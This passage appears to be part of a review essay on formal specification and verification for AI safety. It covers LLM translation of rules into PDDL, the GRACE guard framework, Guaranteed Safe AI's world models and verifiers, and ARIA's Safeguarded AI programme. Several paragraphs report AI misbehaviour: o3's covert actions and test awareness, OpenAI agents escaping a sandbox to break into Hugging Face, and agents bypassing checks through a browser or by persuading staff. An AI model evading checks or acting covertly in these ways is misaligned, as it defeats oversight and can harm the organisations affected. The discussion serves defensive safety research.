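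Accuracy on harder problems is less clear. On tasks that involve time or quantities, the final versions from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the automatic checks 93% to 100% of the time, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. Exact matching is a very strict measure. On the original benchmark, every final version from Opus 4.7 was correct, but only 76.7% of those produced without a worked example matched exactly. The true accuracy on the harder problems could therefore be much higher than 25%, but the experiment doesn't show how much higher.

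Rosa and colleagues also checked how well a language model works as a critic. In their main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the files and judged them. They reviewed 24 of the results by hand and agreed with the critic on only 13. It had accepted three files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight that were faithful. Bad criticism can also make a good draft worse. On one set of tasks, the share of files that matched the reference exactly fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after revision. A stronger critic might do better, but files approved by a small model still need human review.

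People's own wording is usually messier than a benchmark's. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used 90 goals written by staff at their company, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, though they did not have to translate the starting situation.

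Half of the goals, 45 in all, could not be expressed with the available objects and predicates. The right answer was to say so, but each model wrote formulas for between two and four of them. An early version of the prompt produced many more such formulas, and Balyo and colleagues reduced the number by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. Anyone who has a model draft safety rules should likewise let it decline, because a formula may look complete even when no available data can settle the question.

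These results suggest that a strong model can translate a clear, complete description into a familiar formal language. This ability wouldn't have prevented the refund error, because the faulty rule is a faithful translation of a clear sentence, "Refunds above $50 need approval."

### Testing a rule before using it

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than a formula, so one way to test a rule is to write short example traces, ask the policy's author what should happen in each, and check that the rule gives the same answers. In this table, refunds have a manager's approval only where stated.

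| Example | What the author wants | Check on each call | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Block | Blocks | Blocks |
| $30, then $30 on the same order | Block the second | Allows both | Blocks the second |
| $30 on each of two orders | Allow both | Allows both | Allows both |
| $30 that the bank rejects, then $30 on the same order | Allow the second | Allows the second | Blocks the second |
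| $60 with approval, then $5 on the same order | Undecided | Allows the second | Blocks the second |

The fourth example shows a mistake in the repaired rule, which counts every attempted refund, even if no money reached the customer. It should count only refunds that succeeded. The last example raises a question that the author has to answer before anyone can say which rule is right.

Testing a rule on example traces finds only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. A solver can search for others by looking for a trace that one version of the rule accepts and another rejects. If one language model drafts the check on each call and another drafts the check on the total, the solver will find a pair of refunds that one check allows and the other rejects. The author then only has to say whether the shop should allow that pair. If both models make the same mistake, though, the solver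 finds no difference.

As a related test for planning problems, Rosa and colleagues suggest checking whether a plan that solves the translated problem also solves the reference problem. This would catch only the differences that affect the plan, but it needs a reference problem, which a company writing a new policy won't have.

Another option is to translate the rule back into plain language. The faulty rule becomes "a refund may go ahead if that refund is $50 or less, or if a manager has approved it". The words "that refund" might prompt the author to ask about several small refunds. The translator should work only from the formula, because a language model that has also read the original policy may repeat the policy and hide the error.

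The translator can also ask questions at the start. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, a tool that asks the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. They report that some errors still remain, particularly with new or ambiguous requirements. This is to be expected, because a tool can only ask about an ambiguity it detects, and the refund policy, for example, doesn't look ambiguous to most readers.

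### Rules that nobody can list in full

These tests work when the author can recognise a violation and software can read the facts that make it one. "Do not mislead the customer" meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger asks what they can have instead. The agent replies that they can have a voucher. This is true, but a passenger who is also entitled to cash will probably conclude that they aren't.

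A developer could require the agent to mention cash refunds whenever it offers a voucher. That fixes this case, but the agent might mislead the next passenger about baggage fees or a connection that is too short. The developer could instead require the agent to disclose everything relevant, but software can't determine what is relevant, and a long enough list of conditions can mislead by burying the one that matters. Software can still enforce parts of the norm, for instance by checking every price the agent quotes against the database, though a true but misleading answer would pass that check.

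### GRACE: explicit reasons and a guard

Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE for norms that depend on context and can conflict. It doesn't require a complete list of rules in advance. Developers start with some general reasons for acting, and an adviser corrects them case by case. GRACE has three modules:

1. **The moral module** compares the facts of the situation with its list of reasons and derives which types of action are permitted. It has to use explicit logic.
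2. **The decision module** contains the AI agent itself. It chooses a specific action that serves its task and belongs to a permitted type.
3. **The guard** checks whether the chosen action really is of a permitted type. If not, it blocks the action and can ask for another.

Each entry in the moral module's list has the form "if P, that is a reason to do φ", where φ is a type of action, such as "report the risk", that many specific actions could fit. Some entries take priority over others. When a stronger reason overrides a lower-ranked one, the lower-ranked reason stays on the list and applies again when the stronger one is absent.

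Jahn and colleagues use the example of an imaginary therapy assistant, though they say they are not endorsing the use of AI for therapy. The example starts with a reason to protect private data and a reason to follow any wish the patient expresses. The patient's wish takes priority, so the assistant may share private data if the patient wants it to.

A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant has no effective way to get help and does nothing. The adviser responds that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this as a new reason and ranks it above privacy.

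| Situation | Reasons that apply | Permitted types of action |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message, before the correction | The location is private | Protect the location |
| The same message, after the correction | The location is private; harm is foreseeable, which takes priority | Report the risk |
| The patient also asks the assistant not to intervene | The location is private; harm is foreseeable; the patient has expressed a wish | Report the risk, or follow the wish |

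In the last situation, both of the other reasons outrank privacy, but nobody has ranked them against each other. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision module has to choose. Its choice might depend on how serious the danger is and whether an intervention is likely to work. If it chooses to report the risk by phone, the guard can block the call unless it is to an emergency number.

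The adviser could be a person, an expert committee or a set of professional rules. When the adviser reports a mistake, the moral module checks whether its own list was wrong or the other modules let through an action it hadn't permitted. It revises the list in the first case and passes on the correction in the second.

### What GRACE leaves to learned judgement

The therapy case is a worked illustration, not an experiment. There are two proof-of-concept implementations so far, one using a reinforcement-learning agent and the other a language model. Jahn and colleagues are building a full version as open-source software. They plan to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows its norms, and how well real people can act as advisers. They have not yet chosen a logical language for describing types of action or a way to generate the guard automatically from those descriptions.

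The example also shows how much GRACE still depends on learned judgement to recognise that a message reveals a location and that harm is foreseeable. If a learned component misses a veiled threat of self-harm, the reason for reporting it never applies, however high its priority. The guard can check a phone number, but judging whether a reply misleads a distressed patient is as hard for software as recognising private content in an email. Jahn and colleagues accept that some of the guard's checks may be probabilistic at best.

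The hardest choice in the example is between reporting the risk and following the patient's wish, and GRACE leaves it to the agent. Leaving an undecided case to the agent is reasonable when little is at stake, but here the agent is permitted to let the patient go. I would want the adviser to settle such conflicts in simulated conversations before any patient used the system. The list improves only after somebody notices a failure, and its quality depends on how good the adviser is.

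Developers who use constitution-based training believe that a model must itself be disposed to follow norms like "do not mislead". They write principles in ordinary language and train the model to act on them, expecting it to apply them to cases that nobody listed. This suits the voucher example, because a model that understands what the passenger will conclude can correct a false impression, whatever the topic. Dantas and colleagues object that such principles have no formal meaning, so two of them may conflict and nobody can prove that the model follows any of them.

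Some evidence suggests that training of this kind works, but it is hard to interpret. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, learned to reason about rules against covert actions. On 26 tests unlike its training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The share of runs in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the experimenters found that awareness of a test reduces covert actions. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that some of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. However, a rise of 2.2 percentage points is too small to explain all of the improvement unless the model often recognised tests without mentioning them.

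For "do not mislead", the two approaches differ less than their supporters suggest, because GRACE also needs a trained model to recognise when a statement misleads. Its explicit reasons are more useful when the same conflict recurs and people can describe it, such as privacy against a risk of harm. A clinic could then correct the ranking directly. A useful experiment would give the same difficult conversations to a constitution-trained model with and without GRACE, and have clinicians judge the replies. If the model did as well alone, a clinic might still want the explicit ranking to explain decisions, but it would have less reason to expect GRACE to make them safer.

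## What a guarantee for the whole system depends on

Monitors, shields and proof checkers each enforce a rule on one part of a system, such as an agent's tool calls or a car's brakes. The Guaranteed Safe AI research agenda extends this approach to the whole system and its effects on the world. It aims for a mathematical guarantee that an AI system will not cause harm, or that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit.

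*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the agenda and argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. It compares AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### The three parts

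A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how each output could affect the world. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates DNA sequences to disease, and the specification sets a limit on risk. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier can show that its risk is below that limit. Checking each order against a list of known dangerous sequences would be simpler, but it would miss any that weren't listed.

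Outsiders can audit all three parts. A regulator could reject the risk limit, dispute an assumption in the world model or run the proof through its own checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide which risks are acceptable.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
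| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: tests that would eventually cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

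Many of the methods in earlier sections can be placed on these scales. A constitution that a language model interprets is a level 2 specification, and the hand-written rules for the airline agent are level 3. Xie and colleagues' stop-sign rule is level 4, because it relies on a network to recognise the sign. A verifier that uses automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour is at level 4 or 5. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need at least level 8.

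A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, is only as reliable as the simulator. The levels also don't indicate how feasible an approach is. For example, nobody has a level 7 specification or knows how to write one.

### How component guarantees combine

A single proof about a whole car would be enormous, so engineers prove properties of its components and combine the results. They can do this with assume–guarantee contracts, which state the conditions each component requires and the behaviour it guarantees when those conditions hold.

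| Component | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Visibility is at least 50 metres | Each reading is within 0.5 metres of the true gap |
| Shield | Each reading is within 0.5 metres, and full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s² | The car starts braking while it can still stop in time |
| Brakes | The road is dry and the brakes are in working order | Full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s² |

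Suppose one component guarantees G₁ whenever assumption A₁ holds, and a second guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. If G₁ implies A₂, then G₂ holds whenever A₁ does. Here, the guarantees of the sensor and the brakes together imply the shield's assumption, so the car stops in time whenever visibility is at least 50 metres, the road is dry and the brakes work. If the sensor guaranteed readings only to within 1 metre, the engineers could not draw this conclusion, even if every component met its contract.

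Terms also have to mean the same thing for every component. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a contract between a neural and a symbolic component should specify units, coordinate systems, time periods and the treatment of uncertainty. If the sensor measures the distance to an obstacle from the roof and the shield measures it from the front bumper, the car could hit the obstacle while each team believes its component met its contract.

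Contracts that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each promises to stay on its own side as long as the other does. If both cross at the same moment, neither has broken its contract. The solution is to make each robot's promise about its next step depend only on what the other has done so far. If both start on the correct side, both must stay there for the first step, and therefore for the second, and so on.

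If the components' guarantees can fail, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failure. If the sensor fails on at most one journey in 1,000 and the brakes on at most one in 10,000, the chance that at least one fails on a journey is at most 11 in 10,000. This holds whether or not the failures are related.

Backups can reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether the failures are independent. Two independent sensors that each fail on one journey in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million. But if fog makes both fail on one journey in 2,000, they fail together at least 500 times as often.

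Neural components often have no contract, because nobody can define correct perception precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still define safety for a whole car, for example as not hitting anything. Researchers have developed methods to derive component contracts from such a requirement. Marra and colleagues still consider it an open research problem to establish when guarantees about components extend to the complete system.

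### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a relevant way. The proof puts no limit on harm in that case, so we have to allow for a probability of up to 1:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is therefore about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would barely change this, but halving the chance of a modelling error would halve it. The true risk may be far below 1%, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If we knew that harm followed in at most 1% of such cases, the bound would fall to about one in 10,000. But both that figure and the original estimate that the model has a 1% chance of being wrong would have to come from outside the proof.

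Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. In a simple version, the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows, so even a small ε matters over a long run, as does a small error rate per action for an agent.

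They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, comparing the world model's predictions with what happens, and switching to a backup if the two differ. This works well for errors that show up early, but it doesn't help if the model overestimates how well a car brakes in the rain and nothing reveals the mistake until the car has to stop.

A capable AI can make modelling errors more dangerous by searching for plans that score well. Suppose the verifier approves 1,000 plans, 10 of which are dangerous because the model is wrong about them. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if the same error gives those 10 plans the highest predicted profits, an AI that picks the plan with the highest predicted profit will always pick a dangerous one.

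### Actions that never reach the verifier

A verifier can block only the actions that pass through it, so Dalrymple and colleagues require it to approve every output before that output can affect the world. In computer security, this requirement is called complete mediation.

Suppose the airline's booking software refuses to let the agent cancel a trip that is already under way. If the agent also has a web browser, it may be able to log in to the public website as the customer and cancel the trip there. The check on its tool calls still works, but the cancellation doesn't go through it.

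Developers can put the check in front of the reservation database and give the database password only to the checking program. This is safer than trying to list every route and put a check on each, because they might miss one. With this design, any other route fails as long as the agent can't read the password, change the checking program or get another program with access to act for it. Developers also need evidence that these conditions hold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Baum and colleagues mention.

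An agent can also get around a restriction by talking to people. If it can't cancel a trip itself, it could persuade an employee to do it. To prevent this, the verifier would have to check the agent's messages as well as its tool calls, which would require a world model that predicts how people respond to those messages.

### What ARIA has changed and built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme based on these ideas. Its first leader, David Dalrymple, planned to develop tools for writing world models and proofs, train an AI to use them, and test the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The trained AI would act as a "gatekeeper" that checks other AI systems. Nine UK teams were to work on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop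 safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the programme's machine-learning work, but cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that new models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus.

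Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. The programme's new plan, which Ammann published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million to the tools. It also drops one of the original aims, which was to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack.

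ARIA funds 22 projects on the theory behind the tools. Together they are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. The languages have to handle systems that combine software, physical motion and chance. Robert Atkey and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who proposed proof-carrying neurosymbolic code, lead one project. Other teams are working on a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, and on ways for people to review what AI agents have written.

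According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In September 2026, ARIA opened a further call for proposals, under which teams are to work in eight-week cycles and a separate team is to attack each system they verify.

In early December 2026, the programme page listed the eight projects' goals but no results. One of the earlier application teams had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, but ARIA has not yet reported a working system that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier for a real-world application. The programme ends in late 2027.

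### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics, including Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, doubt that such guarantees are possible outside narrow settings. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, a verifier needs an accurate model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure. Societies are even harder to model, because people change their behaviour in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine earlier safety estimates.

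One reply is to use a conservative model, which covers everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from a car's path and can walk at up to 2 m/s. They could reach the path in one second. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in that time only from 5 m/s (18 km/h) or less, ignoring any delay. If it passes at that speed or less, it can therefore be guaranteed to stop in time, without any prediction of whether the pedestrian will step out.

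Conservative models work well for cars, with some loss of speed, but much less well for an AI that gives advice. If such a model allows people to respond to a sentence in any way, every sentence could lead to harm, and the verifier has to reject them all. To rule out the far-fetched responses, someone would need a reliable theory of how people behave, which conservative models were meant to make unnecessary.

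AI could also help to write the models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could turn scientific knowledge into readable programs, which human experts would then audit. They see predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges, and accept that there may be no model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

Their most ambitious reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models of it must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, in a form nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything that could go wrong.

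They also rightly point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't justify believing the resulting number, especially if the public hears "one in a million" without the 1% chance that the model is wrong.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict outcomes, and someone would still have to define which of them count as harm. Much simpler rules are easy to get wrong, as the split refunds showed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm well can stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

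Ammann's plan includes specifications that compare an action with doing nothing, for instance by limiting the chance that the action leads to harm that would not otherwise have occurred. The comparison is clear when doing nothing means not making a molecule. But if an AI already runs a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout, and almost any action would look safe next to that. So the choice of baseline can matter as much as the definition of harm.

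The proponents' best reply is that many useful specifications can be written without mentioning harm. A computer can be built to reject logins without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesizer can be built not to make any pathogen on a specified list. Dalrymple and colleagues call these low-hanging fruit and think they would be valuable even if the larger agenda failed. But this reply gives up much of the original claim, because a collection of narrow guarantees covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of and described.

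They also argue that most other approaches to safety need a formal objective too. That is only partly true, because developers can train a model on people's judgements of particular answers without ever defining harm. Such training gives no guarantee, but it can cover cases that nobody has written a rule for. AI systems may eventually help by suggesting definitions and finding cases where two definitions give different answers, though people would still have to decide which answer they wanted.

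### From proofs about code to machines

A proof about a program usually assumes that the computer runs each instruction correctly, but real computers don't always do so. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change data in neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues say that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting such physical weaknesses.

One proposal is to extend the proofs down to the hardware. Engineers would verify simple sensors, memory and processors against the laws of physics, then build larger systems from these parts. The hardware would also erase its secret keys if somebody tampered with it. But a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that a particular chip matches the design, or that a data centre is running the model its owner claims. Similarly, Ammann acknowledges that anyone who receives a proof from another organisation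 needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

Verified software can still remove many ways of attacking a system. HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, produced verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it, according to Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA (2026) argues that reducing the opportunities for cyberattacks lets defenders concentrate on other dangers. This is a good argument for verification, but it supports a claim of reduced risk rather than a guarantee for the whole machine.

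### Cost and competition

Verification has also been slow. Ammann reports that verifying seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. Developers would also have to redo some of the proofs whenever the code changed. A company that skipped verification could release its product much sooner.

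Proponents expect AI to reduce the work by writing the proofs, which a small program can then check. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but in a real project people have to write or review both the specifications and the world model, and a program can't check whether either matches reality. An AI that drafts the world model could leave out a danger, by accident or deliberately, and the proof would still pass the check. Ammann lists as an open question how far the programme's success depends on the AI agents being aligned and reliable.

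Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems to share much of the remaining cost, because later systems can reuse the same specifications and tools. They also argue that rival companies or countries could use proofs to check each other's compliance without much trust, as countries do with inspections under nuclear treaties. Both arguments are plausible, but a competitor who refuses to take part would still have an advantage. For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the agents less useful.

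The critics have been right about competition so far. ARIA says that the pace of AI progress disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Its move to cybersecurity is a sensible response, because a verified firewall can protect a water plant from attack whether or not the attacker's AI is constrained. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose developers choose, or are required, to use it. But a firewall can't prevent harm from an AI that the plant's own operators have let inside.
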